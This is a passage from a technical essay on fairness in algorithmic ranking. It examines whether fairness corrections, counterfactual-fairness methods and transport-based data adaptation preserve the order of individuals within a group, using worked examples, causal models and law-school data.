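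Kim and colleagues' test for decisions doesn't detect the problem either. The only changes are that some women gain places and some men lose them, so both groups pass. Rational ordering does detect it, because it compares the final decisions with the probabilities behind them. An auditor who wants to know whether a method has reordered people should therefore check the final decisions against the original scores.

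Randomness also affects methods that aren't designed to flip decisions at random. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained several methods ten times each and recorded whose decisions differed from the original model's. On the Adult dataset, adversarial debiasing changed 11.6% of decisions in an average run, but only 4.2% of people had their decision changed in all ten runs. For Learning Fair Representations, the figures were 11.7% and 2.4%. Separate cut-offs were much more stable, at 8.6% and 8.5%.

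If Clara gets a place in one run and Dina gets it in the next, at least one of those runs violates the order between the two women, whichever of them ranks higher. Unstable methods therefore at least sometimes break the order within a group when its members compete for the same place.

Krco and colleagues also compared methods with similar accuracy and group fairness. Of the people whose decisions at least one method changed, fewer than 9% had them changed by every method. The choice of method therefore affects whose decisions change, but this figure doesn't measure reordering. In Krco and colleagues' illustration, one method closes a gap by rejecting a man and another by accepting a woman. Both methods could still preserve the order within each group.

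Not every correction of decisions varies like this. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested corrections to a commercial system that predicts which students are at risk. Its correction for residency changed 706 predictions, all for international students, in each of 20 runs with different random seeds. The identical count doesn't prove that the same 706 students were affected every time.

### Rankings by language models

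When language models rank job applicants, the original order can be unstable even before anyone corrects it. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested whether four language models could choose the stronger of two résumés. All four picked the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first, so for those models the order of presentation could decide who won.

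An employer who applied a fairness correction to such a model and then calculated tau would measure the effect of shuffling the résumés along with the effect of the correction. One remedy is to average each applicant's result over every possible order of presentation. *Can AI Judge You?* ran all 24 orders for lists of four candidates, but a list of ten has more than 3.6 million.

Language-based rankers could also reward resemblance to a group, as the hiring model did with hair length. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) describes a way to test for this, using two versions of a candidate's profile that differ only in how they present the person's group. Each version is ranked against the same competitors to measure how many places the candidate moves. If the wording alone moves a woman past other women, the ranker is reordering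 members of the same group for a reason unrelated to their qualifications.

No study of language models appears to have repeated Goethals and colleagues' comparison, which calculated tau within each group before and after a correction. Recent studies of fairness within groups have usually measured inequality instead. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) found that when a language model made recommendations, their quality varied more within groups of users than between them. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) found that only one of the training methods it compared reduced inequality within groups, by about 3% on Adult when the groups were men and women. Such measures depend on the size of people's benefits, not on who receives them, so the inequality between Clara and Dina would stay the same if they exchanged results.

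## How can an order be compared across counterfactual worlds?

Goethals and colleagues could calculate tau because they had both rankings, one from the original scores and one from the corrected scores. Many fairness claims concern a ranking that nobody has observed, such as how Clara and Dina would rank if both had been men. To compare such a ranking with the actual one, a researcher has to describe a counterfactual world where a protected attribute or its effects are different. This requires an assumption about how each person's place in that world relates to their place in this one, and the assumption largely determines whether the order is preserved.

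### Inferring, changing and recomputing

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation calculates a variable from its direct causes and a background term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, use an example in which a health score $X_2$ depends on the expression of a gene $X_1$, on whether the person smokes ($A = 1$) and on a background term $U_2$:

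$$X_2 = \alpha X_1 + \beta A + U_2 .$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is −10, and a smoker with a gene value of 5 has a health score of 60. To find her score as a non-smoker, a researcher first infers her background term, which is 60 − 10 + 10 = 60. The researcher then sets $A$ to 0, keeps the gene value and background term the same, and recomputes her score as 10 + 0 + 60 = 70.

The same steps work for the university applicants. Suppose an applicant's score is 80 plus a background term, minus 30 for women. Clara's 60 implies a background term of 10, and Dina's 40 implies −10. As men they would score 90 and 70, so Clara would stay 20 points ahead. De Lara and Ganassali prove that linear models with added background terms shift every member of a group by the same amount. Such a model therefore keeps the order on each variable, but it fits the data only if the groups' distributions differ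 in nothing but their averages.

The inference step doesn't always give a single answer. If a record shows only that a student passed an exam, many levels of preparation are consistent with it. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, point out that an observation generally leaves a distribution of possible background factors. They study "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the equations fixed and trace a different result back to different background factors. When the background factors are uncertain, a researcher can at best give a probability that one person would rank above another.

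### Three ways to compare an order

Definition 8 compares the original order with the corrected order in the actual world. Anyone with both sets of scores can check it without a causal model.

A researcher can also ask whether a group's order would stay the same in a counterfactual world, for example whether Clara would still be ahead of Dina if both had been men. The data don't include the score either woman would have had as a man, so the answer depends on a causal model.

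We can also rank everyone on one list in a world where sex has no effect. Clara might then rank above Boris, although her actual score is 10 points lower. Definition 8 doesn't cover such pairs, but their order matters to a university with one place left.

The answers can conflict. If sexism had lowered Dina's score by 30 points and Clara's by only 5, as in the earlier objection to the merit argument, the order-keeping correction would satisfy Definition 8 but rank the two women in the reverse of the order they would have had as men.

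### What the data leave open

Suppose that women as a group would have had the same distribution of scores as men if they had been men. If the men scored 90 and 70, one of Clara and Dina would then have scored 90 and the other 70, but the assumption doesn't determine which. Clara would have scored 90 under one causal model and Dina under another, and both models fit every observed score equally well.

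More data of the same kind would not help. De Lara and Ganassali give the example of a clinical trial, which can show that a treatment raises the recovery rate. But if a patient called Alice took the treatment and recovered, no experiment can show whether she would have recovered without it. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) defines counterfactuals through an explicit choice of joint distribution across worlds, while the distribution for each world stays fixed.

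Silva's model shows how much depends on this choice. Each person has two potential scores, one for each value of the protected attribute, and the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. The average and spread of each score can be estimated from data, but $\rho$ can't, because only one of each person's scores is ever observed.

Measure scores in standard deviations from the group's average. A woman at $z$ then has an expected score of $\rho z$ as a man, with a variance of $1-\rho^2$ around it. (Silva prints this formula for scores with an average of 1, but it holds only when the average is 0.) Take two women at 1 and 0.5, and suppose that the random parts of their counterfactual scores are independent. The expected gap between them is $0.5\rho$ and its variance is $2(1-\rho^2)$, so the chance that their order survives is

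$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5\,\rho}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right).$$

Across all pairs in the group, the expected share that change places is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Chance that the two women keep their order | Share of all pairs that change places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, one pair in five switches order. Pairs that are further apart are less likely to switch. At the same correlation, two women who are two standard deviations apart have a 97% probability of keeping their order.

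Using quantile mapping as a correction in the actual world requires no assumption about $\rho$. But if a university describes the corrected score as what a woman would have scored as a man, it assumes rank invariance, meaning that $\rho = 1$ and she would hold the same quantile in both worlds.

Researchers can avoid choosing a single value by reporting a range. Silva recommends more work on partial identification, which finds every answer consistent with the data and the assumptions a researcher is willing to defend. With no restriction on $\rho$, which can also be negative, the chance that the two women keep their order could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If experts could justify a correlation of at least 0.8, the range would narrow to between 68% and 100%. However, they would have to justify it from knowledge about how scores arise, because even a perfect experiment couldn't estimate the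 correlation.

### Rank invariance and its weaker relative

Economists encountered the same problem when they studied programmes such as job training. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Wüthrich (2020), in *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression*, trace the use of rank invariance to a 1974 paper by the statistician Kjell Doksum. He thought of a person's rank as reflecting an underlying "proneness", as in being prone to learn fast or to grow taller. Write $U_d$ for a person's rank in state $d$, such as with or without training. Rank invariance then requires

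$$U_d = U \quad \text{for every } d .$$

Under this assumption, someone who would be at the 70th percentile of earnings without training would also be at the 70th percentile with it. A researcher can then calculate the effect on that person by comparing the 70th percentiles of the two earnings distributions, without observing the same person in both states.

Chernozhukov and colleagues consider this too strong for many applications, because different hidden traits may matter in different states. For example, Jenkins's student ranked higher at her deprived school because she was desperate to escape it, but that desperation would not have raised her rank at a better school.

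In 2005, Chernozhukov and Hansen introduced rank similarity, a weaker condition than rank invariance. It allows a person's rank to move up or down at random, as long as these movements have the same distribution in every state. Dong and Shen (2015), in *Testing for Rank Invariance or Similarity in Program Evaluation*, illustrate the difference with a class of students and their clones. Both groups take the same test, and being a clone has no effect. A student and her clone may still get different scores by luck, so rank invariance fails. But if they could repeat the test indefinitely, both would have the same distribution of ranks, so rank similarity holds.

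Rank similarity is not enough to keep two individuals in order. To see this, split a person's standardised score in world $d$ into a lasting ability $V$ and luck $S_d$, all independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1:

$$z_d = \sqrt{\rho}\,V + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,S_d .$$

The scores in the two worlds have correlation $\rho$, and a person of given ability has the same distribution of ranks in both. Rank similarity therefore holds for every $\rho$ from 0 to 1, even though a third of pairs are in the opposite order in the other world when $\rho = 0.5$.

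Rank similarity protects an order between types of people. *On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables* (2025) links it to preserving stochastic dominance. One distribution stochastically dominates another if it is at least as high at every quantile. If the outcomes of women with strong school records dominate those of women with weak records in one world, they also do so in the other. That supports ranking the first type above the second, but it doesn't settle which of two women with the same record would have the higher outcome.

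Researchers who drop or weaken these assumptions can usually calculate only bounds, not a single estimate. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) derives bounds on treatment effects with and without rank similarity, and finds that assuming rank similarity separately among people with the same recorded characteristics can give wider bounds than assuming it for the whole population.

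### What tests can detect

Researchers can't compare one person's ranks in two worlds, but they can compare the ranks of similar people. If rank similarity holds, people with the same recorded characteristics, such as age and education, must have the same distribution of ranks with and without a programme. Dong and Shen built a test based on this implication. Rank invariance implies rank similarity, so a failed test is evidence against both.

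Dong and Shen tested for rank similarity in a large American job training programme and found strong evidence against it for both men and women. Men changed ranks throughout the earnings distribution, while women did so mainly near the bottom. As a check, they repeated the test using age, which training can't affect, as the outcome and found no violation.

Evidence from schools supports the same conclusion. In *Testing Rank Similarity*, Frandsen and Lefgren (2018) used data from Tennessee's STAR experiment, which varied class sizes, and found that systematic changes in rank can be statistically and economically important. Dong and Shen analysed the same experiment and found that small classes helped boys and narrowed the gender gap in test scores.

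A test like this can refute rank invariance but can't confirm it. Suppose Clara and Dina have the same age, school and family income, and would swap ranks in the counterfactual world. Their swap leaves the distribution of ranks among such women unchanged, so the test can't detect it. Dong and Shen therefore describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient.

A university could run a similar check for sex using a characteristic that sex doesn't affect. Parents' income before a child's birth is a reasonable candidate. If poor families were otherwise alike whether they had sons or daughters, but their daughters averaged the 30th percentile among women and their sons the 45th among men, rank invariance could not hold for everyone. Equal averages would give some support to rank invariance but would not show that it holds for any particular person.

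The evidence from training and class sizes makes exact rank invariance hard to take for granted, although it doesn't directly measure what would happen if someone's sex or race were different. A difference in sex or race could affect a person's whole upbringing, and these programmes changed much less than that.

### A fictitious world without discrimination

In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) use rank invariance to put men and women on one list. They start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. To decide who counts as equal, they imagine a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which the protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome.

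Their example uses German credit records. They assume that a customer's sex and age influence the amount of credit requested and whether the customer has small savings, and that all four influence the credit risk. They say they chose this causal graph for illustration, without evidence that it is correct. In the fictitious world, sex does not affect the amount, the savings or the risk.

The method gives each woman the value that a man of the same age and rank would have. For a 30-year-old woman who asks for 2,000 marks, it could work like this:

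1. One model predicts the amount from age among women, and another does so among men. Suppose the predictions for 30-year-olds are 1,800 for women and 2,400 for men.
2. The woman's residual is her actual amount minus the prediction for women, which is 200.
3. Her rank is the share of women whose residual is no higher than hers, say 70%.
4. The method takes the men's residual at the same rank, say 350.
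5. It adds this residual to the prediction for men of her age, which gives 2,750.

Bothmann and colleagues call this "warping". They repeat it for savings and, in the training data, for the recorded risk. To warp the risk, they use the woman's warped amount and savings in the prediction for men. They leave men's data unchanged throughout. They then train an ordinary prediction model on the resulting data, without sex as an input. When a new woman applies, the system warps her amount and savings before the model predicts her risk.

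Two women of the same age stay in the same order by amount because a higher amount means a higher residual, although ties can appear. As a simplification, step 3 ranks the residuals of women of all ages together. If amounts vary more among older women, a 60-year-old's rank in this list will differ from her rank among women her age.

Even without such errors, the method doesn't guarantee that women keep their order in the final prediction. When Bothmann and colleagues tested it on the German data, every woman in the test set received a better prediction than before, but the ranking among the women changed. Savings was the feature that changed most. One 22-year-old's record went from small to larger savings, and her predicted chance of being a good risk rose from 58% to 79%. A woman who already had larger savings has less to gain from this step and can drop in the ranking.

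If the original model's scores are the reference, the new order violates Definition 8. Bothmann and colleagues interpret it as a sign that discrimination had not affected all the women equally. That is a coherent reason for reordering, but it depends on the assumed causal graph being correct. The "rank" in the method's name refers to a woman's position on one variable among comparable women, and the method does not guarantee that she keeps her overall position.

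In simulations with the right graph, an average gap of 11 percentage points between men's and women's predictions almost disappeared. When sex also affected age but the graph wrongly left this out, the gap fell from 17 points to about 3.6. The researchers built the fictitious world in these simulations by giving women the corresponding values from the men's distributions. The results therefore show that the method can recover the kind of world it assumes, but not that real people would keep their ranks.

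### Which world to choose

The fictitious world could also give men the values of women at the same rank, or give both groups values in between. Bothmann and colleagues regard these choices as equally valid because all remove the effect of sex. In their simulations, predictions from the two directions of warping had an average rank correlation of 0.96, although the overall level of the predictions changed.

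The choice matters more if rank invariance is false. Return to Silva's model and compare a woman who is one standard deviation above the women's average with a man who is half a standard deviation above the men's. In the men's world, his score is known and hers is uncertain. The chance that she ranks ahead is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho-0.5}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

which is 69% at $\rho = 0.8$ and 50% at $\rho = 0.5$. In the women's world, her score is known and his is uncertain, and her chances rise to 84% and 81%. Whoever moves to the other world can expect to end up closer to the average there, so an above-average person does better when the comparison takes place in their own world. Only when $\rho$ is 1 does the woman rank ahead for certain in both.

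### Adapting education before salary

*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) presents an earlier method that also keeps people's quantiles. In its example, a bank predicts whether a customer will repay a loan, sex affects education, and both affect salary. The method first replaces a woman's education with the level at the same quantile among men. It then finds her salary quantile among women with her original education and gives her the salary at that quantile among men with her new education.

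This method keeps the order of two women's salaries only if they have the same education. Suppose Gina has 12 years of education and earns $40,000, which puts her at the 80th percentile of women with 12 years. Hana has 16 years and earns $38,000, the 30th percentile of women with 16 years. The method might move Gina to 13 years and $46,000, and Hana to 17 years and $50,000. Both keep their quantiles among comparable people, but Hana overtakes Gina because the pay gap between men and women is larger at Hana's level of education.

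Yes-or-no variables add randomness. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of otherwise comparable men have small savings. To match the men, the method leaves two thirds of the women with small savings as they are and moves the other third, chosen at random, to larger savings. Two women with identical records can then receive different data. Bothmann and colleagues avoid this randomness by using fractional savings scores during the warping.

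Plečko and Meinshausen concede that nobody can test the assumption that quantiles stay the same, even in principle. They offer several reasons for it:

- Matching quantiles changes the data as little as possible.
- If two groups differ only in their averages and the difference shrinks to nothing, matching quantiles eventually leaves everyone unchanged.
- People who have equal values on all earlier variables keep their original order.
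- Some influences on a woman's life, such as genetic and parenting factors, would have been the same if she had been born male.
- It would be hard to justify a counterfactual world in which very successful people lost their high rank.

Only the point about shared influences concerns what would have happened, and it supports a positive correlation between the two worlds more than a perfect one. The other points are reasons to find the assumption convenient or fair. The point about successful people comes close to assuming what order preservation is supposed to justify, since a high rank may depend on conditions that don't exist in the counterfactual world.

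Plečko and Meinshausen prove that even if the assumption is wrong, the adapted data have the same distribution for both groups, provided that the causal graph is right and the analyst has not chosen to leave some of sex's effects in place. Any model that uses only these data therefore satisfies demographic parity. But the claim that each woman receives the prediction she would have received as a man no longer holds.

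Bothmann and colleagues' method changes the variables that sex affects and leaves sex itself alone. They see an advantage in not having to ask what a woman would be like as a man, which avoids a philosophical dispute about whether such questions make sense for sex or race. The statistical difficulty remains, because both methods have to assign a man's value to each woman, and both do so by quantile. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that individual effects can't be identified and call their aim "quasi-individual" fairness.

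### When people have several features

With a single score, matching quantiles is the obvious way to keep an order. With several features, "the same rank" has more than one meaning. De Lara and Ganassali compare three methods:

- Optimal transport moves all the features together and keeps the total squared change as small as possible.
- Multivariate quantile matching gives everyone a position relative to a common reference distribution and matches people at the same position.
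- Sequential transport matches quantiles on one feature, then on the next among people with the same value of the first, and so on.

All three reduce to ordinary quantile mapping when there is only one feature. With several features, they generally differ, but they can agree if the features are independent within each group.

The differences can reverse an order. Suppose school grades and test scores are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both sexes. They are unrelated among women and have a correlation of 0.6 among men. Ida has grades of 1.1 and a test score of 0, and Jane has grades of 0 and a test score of 1. The university adds the two numbers.

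| Method | Ida's total | Jane's total |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Sequential, grades first | 1.76 | 0.80 |
| Sequential, test scores first | 0.88 | 1.60 |
| Optimal transport | 1.39 | 1.26 |

With grades first, Ida's grades stay at 1.1, and her test score rises to 0.66 because men with high grades tend to have high test scores. Jane's grades stay at 0 and her test score falls to 0.8. With test scores first, Jane benefits instead. All three methods give women exactly the men's joint distribution of grades and test scores, so we can't tell from the data which one is right.

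Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, propose using a causal graph to set the sequence in which features are transported. If grades influence test scores, grades are transported first. In one of their simulations, a person in the disadvantaged group has a predicted chance of success of 18.2%. As a member of the other group, the same person would have a predicted chance of 61.4% if the first feature causes the second, 56.3% if the second causes the first, and 56.5% under optimal transport.

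*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) instead links the groups' distributions directly, without a full causal model. It proves that optimal transport gives the same results as a structural causal model in specific cases, including the linear models described earlier, which shift everyone in a group equally.

Outside those cases, optimal transport can give answers that no causal model could produce. With three racial groups, for example, converting someone's features from the first group to the second and then to the third should give the same result as converting them directly to the third, because every version of the person has the same background factors. De Lara and Ganassali point out that optimal transport doesn't always pass this check. It always passes with only two groups, but even then, a causal graph without loops gives the same answers as optimal transport only if each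 feature's converted value is an increasing function of its original value alone. Grades and test scores in the example above don't meet this condition.

Sequential transport always corresponds to some causal model without loops, which makes it the safest of the three for researchers who reason with such models. They still have to know the causal order and assume that people keep their quantiles at every step. De Lara and Ganassali warn that a method can seem a natural way to align two distributions and still conflict with an analyst's beliefs about causes.

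On real data, the choice of method sometimes makes little difference to group averages. Fernandes Machado and colleagues compared three methods on American law-school records, using a model that predicted from race and other data whether students would get above-median first-year grades. If the Black students were white, their predictions would rise by an average of 38.1 percentage points with Plečko and Meinshausen's method, 37.3 with optimal transport and 37.2 with sequential transport. When the model didn't use race, the increases were 19.2, 18.2 and 18.2 points. Such agreement is limited evidence about order. In the example of Ida and Jane, all three methods give women as a group the same average total, but they don't all rank the same woman higher.

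## Does counterfactual fairness conflict with preserving order?

A counterfactually fair prediction can preserve the order within each group under some causal models but not under others. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, which a university can achieve by quantile mapping without reordering anyone within a group. They also claim that counterfactual fairness and order preservation are incompatible under some causal models. Silva accepts the first claim in only one direction and finds the second unclear.

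### From counterfactual fairness to parity

According to Rosenblatt and Witter's Theorem 5, every counterfactually fair prediction satisfies demographic parity. Write $\hat Y$ for a person's prediction and $\hat Y_m$ for the prediction that the same person would get as a man. The proof then amounts to

$$P(\hat Y \le y \mid \text{women}) = P(\hat Y_m \le y \mid \text{women}) = P(\hat Y_m \le y \mid \text{men}) = P(\hat Y \le y \mid \text{men}).$$

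The first equality is counterfactual fairness, averaged over all women. The second holds if women and men have the same distribution of background factors, because women treated as men would then get the same distribution of predictions as actual men. The third holds because treating men as men doesn't change their predictions.

The second equality therefore needs the assumption that background factors are independent of protected attributes, which Rosenblatt and Witter call Criteria 3. They derive it from Kusner and colleagues' definition of background factors as factors that no observed variable causes. But a background factor can be correlated with a protected attribute without being caused by it. Suppose a bank gives 70 points to people born in the north of a country and 50 to people born in the south. If 80% of one religious group and 30% of another were born in the north, the groups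 average 66 and 56 points. Changing a person's religion would not change their birthplace, so the score is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, but it fails demographic parity.

*cf is dp*, a plain-language companion to the paper, defends the assumption on moral grounds, arguing that background factors shouldn't depend on a protected attribute if they represent a person's worthiness. This is a good reason to want independent factors, but whether the factors in a particular model are independent is a factual question.

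Silva accepts Theorem 5 for the simplest case, where the prediction uses only background factors and those factors are independent of the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues had proved a similar result in a 2017 appendix, for cases where a person's record determines the relevant background factors exactly.

Exactness matters because their method averages over all the background factors that fit a person's record. Suppose men and women have the same distribution of ability, but a test measures men's ability perfectly and women's with noise that varies as much as ability does. The women's estimated abilities then cluster closer to the average. With normal distributions, about 16% of men but only 8% of women have an estimate more than one standard deviation of ability above the average. A university with that cut-off would admit about twice as large a share of the men, even though the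 two groups have the same abilities and the same average estimate.

Theorem 5 also doesn't cover versions of counterfactual fairness that permit some effects of a protected attribute. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes. Women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into, and within departments the rates did not differ significantly. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) prove that if no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and admission, the original version of counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity here, so the overall gap was unfair by that standard.

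Kusner and colleagues also define a path-dependent version, which can allow sex to affect admission through the choice of department. Bhadane and colleagues show that testing for it in this case means testing whether men and women who apply to the same department have the same chance of admission. Berkeley could pass that test and still admit a smaller share of women than of men overall.

### From parity to counterfactual fairness

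Theorem 4 goes in the opposite direction, from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any prediction that satisfies demographic parity, define each person's background factor as their corrected score, and set a new prediction equal to that factor. The new prediction is counterfactually fair because it stays the same when someone's sex changes and the factor is held fixed.

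Both corrections for the four university applicants satisfy demographic parity, so Theorem 4 applies to both. Clara's background factor is 75 if the university keeps the order and 55 if it swaps the women. Nothing about Clara differs between the two cases, so her "background factor" only records which score the university decided to give her.

Silva's main objection is that this treats a constructed number as a real cause. The university needs a causal model to describe the record Clara would have had as a man, and must then check what score its correction would give that record. Suppose Clara would have scored 90 as a man and Dina 70. The order-keeping correction gives men with those scores 75 and 55, the same corrected scores that Clara and Dina receive as women, so it is counterfactually fair. The swap is not counterfactually fair, because it gives Clara 55 as a woman but would give her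 75 as a man.

If instead, as men, Clara would have scored 70 and Dina 90, the swap is counterfactually fair and the order-keeping correction isn't. So checking for demographic parity can't show which correction treats the women as it would have treated them as men.

Silva's counterexample is the same as the correction in Rosenblatt and Witter's Listing 1, except for its scale. It satisfies demographic parity for normally distributed scores but is counterfactually fair only under rank invariance.

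A causal model can include that assumption by giving each person one background term that stays the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Subtracting the group's effect then leaves a prediction that is counterfactually fair and preserves order within groups, but no experiment can confirm that the term matches anything real about people.

Listings 1 and 2 satisfy demographic parity and preserve order, so Rosenblatt and Witter's Theorem 4 implies that they are counterfactually fair. Yet Rosenblatt and Witter also describe a causal model in which counterfactual fairness and order preservation conflict. They recognise this tension and reply that Theorem 4 still holds because its proof uses a trivial causal model, while Silva thinks the conflict directly refutes the theorem. The theorem does hold if it means only that some causal model exists under which the prediction is counterfactually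 fair. But Clara wants to know how sex affected her actual record, and she can't learn that from a model that the university can invent after choosing her score.

Later researchers have used the equivalence claim in different ways. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) accepts it as proved and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the criteria, noting that a university could satisfy demographic parity by admitting only women who had faced few barriers. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) uses the causal context to relate counterfactual fairness to group measures. Silva advises checking such results for gaps in their assumptions.

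Generali Lince and colleagues prove a narrower equivalence, that in their causal model counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity among people who share the value of a variable calculated from their features and group. Parity across the whole population doesn't guarantee this, because gaps in opposite directions at different values of that variable could cancel out.

### Charm and height

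Rosenblatt and Witter claim in Proposition 9 that counterfactual fairness can conflict with order preservation. In their example, employability is the sum of problem solving and networking. Networking equals charisma for short people and twice charisma for tall people. The two people in the example, here called Teal and Lucas, are both short.

| | Problem solving | Charisma | Employability if short | Employability if tall |
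|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teal | 9 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Lucas | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Teal is ahead in the actual world, but Lucas would be ahead if both were tall. Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that a counterfactually fair algorithm does not always preserve the order within a group.

The example as stated doesn't prove this. It compares two people's employability in two worlds, whereas Definition 8 compares a reference order with a corrected order in the actual world. Employability is also not a counterfactually fair prediction, because it changes with height. A fair prediction could use only problem solving and charisma. Neither Teal's nor Lucas's prediction would then change with height, so their predicted order could not reverse between the two worlds.

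That argument assumes that each person's prediction is identical in every world, but the usual definition requires only that it have the same distribution. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version that requires the same value, and the two versions are equivalent when the background factors fully determine the prediction. If an algorithm instead added separate random noise in each world, Teal and Lucas could swap order by chance.

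Silva objects that the proof relies on dependence between people, which counterfactual fairness doesn't consider because it checks one person at a time. Silva also finds the reference order unclear. If it is the order of true outcomes, no prediction can match it perfectly unless the features determine the outcome. For example, two students with identical records may earn different grades, but any prediction based on those records has to be the same for both.

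The proposition's conclusion is nevertheless correct, and adding two tall people to the same model proves it. Uma has Teal's problem solving and charisma, and Victor has Lucas's. With employability as the reference score, Teal leads Lucas by 10 to 9 among short people, while Victor leads Uma by 14 to 11 among tall people. A counterfactually fair prediction based on background factors must be the same for Teal and Uma, and the same for Lucas and Victor, because each pair differs only in height. Definition 8 requires Teal to stay ahead of Lucas and Uma to stay behind Victor, so no set of predictions can satisfy both criteria.

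The earlier example, where feature-by-feature repair reversed the order of P and Q, shows the same conflict. Suppose the first feature is a background factor multiplied by 3 in their group and by 1 in the other groups. The repair then recovers the factor, so adding the repaired features gives a counterfactually fair prediction, even though it ranks Q above P, reversing their original order. Changing the weights would only move the reversals to the other groups, so better repair software can't remove the conflict.

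The condition for avoiding it can be stated exactly. Let $r_g(u)$ be the reference score of someone in group $g$ with background factors $u$, and suppose that records reveal these factors exactly and that every combination of factors occurs in every group. A counterfactually fair prediction without random noise can then preserve order in every group if and only if, for any two combinations $u$ and $v$,

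$$r_g(u) < r_g(v) \quad \text{in one group implies} \quad r_h(u) < r_h(v) \quad \text{in every other group } h .$$

If this condition holds, the university can give everyone the score they would have had in one chosen group. If it fails for any two combinations, the argument about Uma and Victor applies. For a single score, the condition amounts to rank invariance.

### When the two agree

The condition holds in many simple models. Kusner and colleagues describe a university that predicts success after graduation from students' grades. Latent talent $U$ and gender $A$ affect both grades $X$ and success $Y$:

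$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U + \eta A .$$

A regression of success on grades and gender then predicts $\gamma U + \eta A$. (The printed formula has a different coefficient on talent, but the two equations imply this one.) The prediction isn't counterfactually fair, because $\eta A$ changes with gender. Dropping that term leaves $\gamma U$, which is counterfactually fair. Dropping it also keeps the women in order, because every woman's prediction changes by the same amount.

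If gender had no direct effect on success, $\eta$ would be 0 and the regression would be counterfactually fair without correction. Kusner and colleagues show this with an example in which aggressive drivers and members of a certain race are more likely to drive red cars, but only aggressiveness causes accidents. A car insurer's linear regression on both car colour and race subtracts the effect of race and leaves aggressiveness. If the insurer used car colour alone, it would overcharge members of that race.

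The agreement extends to linear models with several features. Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 method first predicts each feature from the protected attributes. It then uses the residuals, the actual values minus these predictions, to predict the outcome. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a standard result about regression, implies that the residuals get exactly the same weights as the original features would get in a least-squares regression that also included the protected attributes. For a person with features $x$ in group $g$, the two predictions are

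$$b \cdot x + a_g \qquad \text{and} \qquad b \cdot (x - m_g) + a ,$$

where $b$ contains the weights, $m_g$ the feature values predicted for the group, and $a_g$ and $a$ are constants. Two people in the same group have the same $a_g$ and $m_g$, so the gap between them is $b \cdot (x_i - x_j)$ under either method.

Suppose the weights are 0.3 for college grades and 0.05 for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Of two students in the same group, the first has grades of 3.0 and an LSAT score of 30, and the second has 3.4 and 26. Without the group's constant, the full regression gives them 2.40 and 2.32. If the group averages 2.9 and 29, the first student's residuals are 0.1 and 1, and the second's are 0.5 and −3. The residual method gives them 0.08 and 0. The first student leads by 0.08 under both methods.

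Level 3 therefore preserves the full regression's order within every group. Its predictions are counterfactually fair if group membership only adds a fixed amount to each feature. They also have the same average in every group if the regressions include a separate term for each group. Demographic parity further requires the predictions to have the same spread and shape in every group.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (2023) extends the same approach by allowing any machine-learning method to remove the effects of group membership. It assumes that the effects of group membership and of the other variables add together, which rules out cases like charisma counting double for tall people. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem covers only linear least squares, so it doesn't guarantee that more flexible models will keep the order.

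### The law-school experiment

Rosenblatt and Witter tested the criteria on law-school records, using the data set and causal model from Kusner and colleagues. The data come from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task is to predict first-year grades from LSAT scores, undergraduate grades, race and sex. They divided the students into four groups by race and sex and compared six linear predictors:

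- The full model uses all the features, including race and sex.
- Level 1 leaves out race and sex but keeps the other features.
- Level 2 estimates each student's unobserved knowledge and predicts from that.
- Level 3 predicts from residuals.
- Listings 1 and 2 are the two order-preserving corrections described earlier, applied to the full model's scores.

The table shows each predictor's root mean squared error and the Kruskal–Wallis statistic $H$, which measures how much the groups' average ranks differ when all students are ranked together. If all four groups had the same distribution, $H$ would exceed about 7.8 only 5% of the time. The last two columns show the errors that Kusner and colleagues reported for matching models and those from a later replication, *Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference*.

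| Predictor | $H$ | Error, Rosenblatt and Witter | Error, Kusner and colleagues | Error, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 829 | 0.881 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| Level 1 | 221 | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
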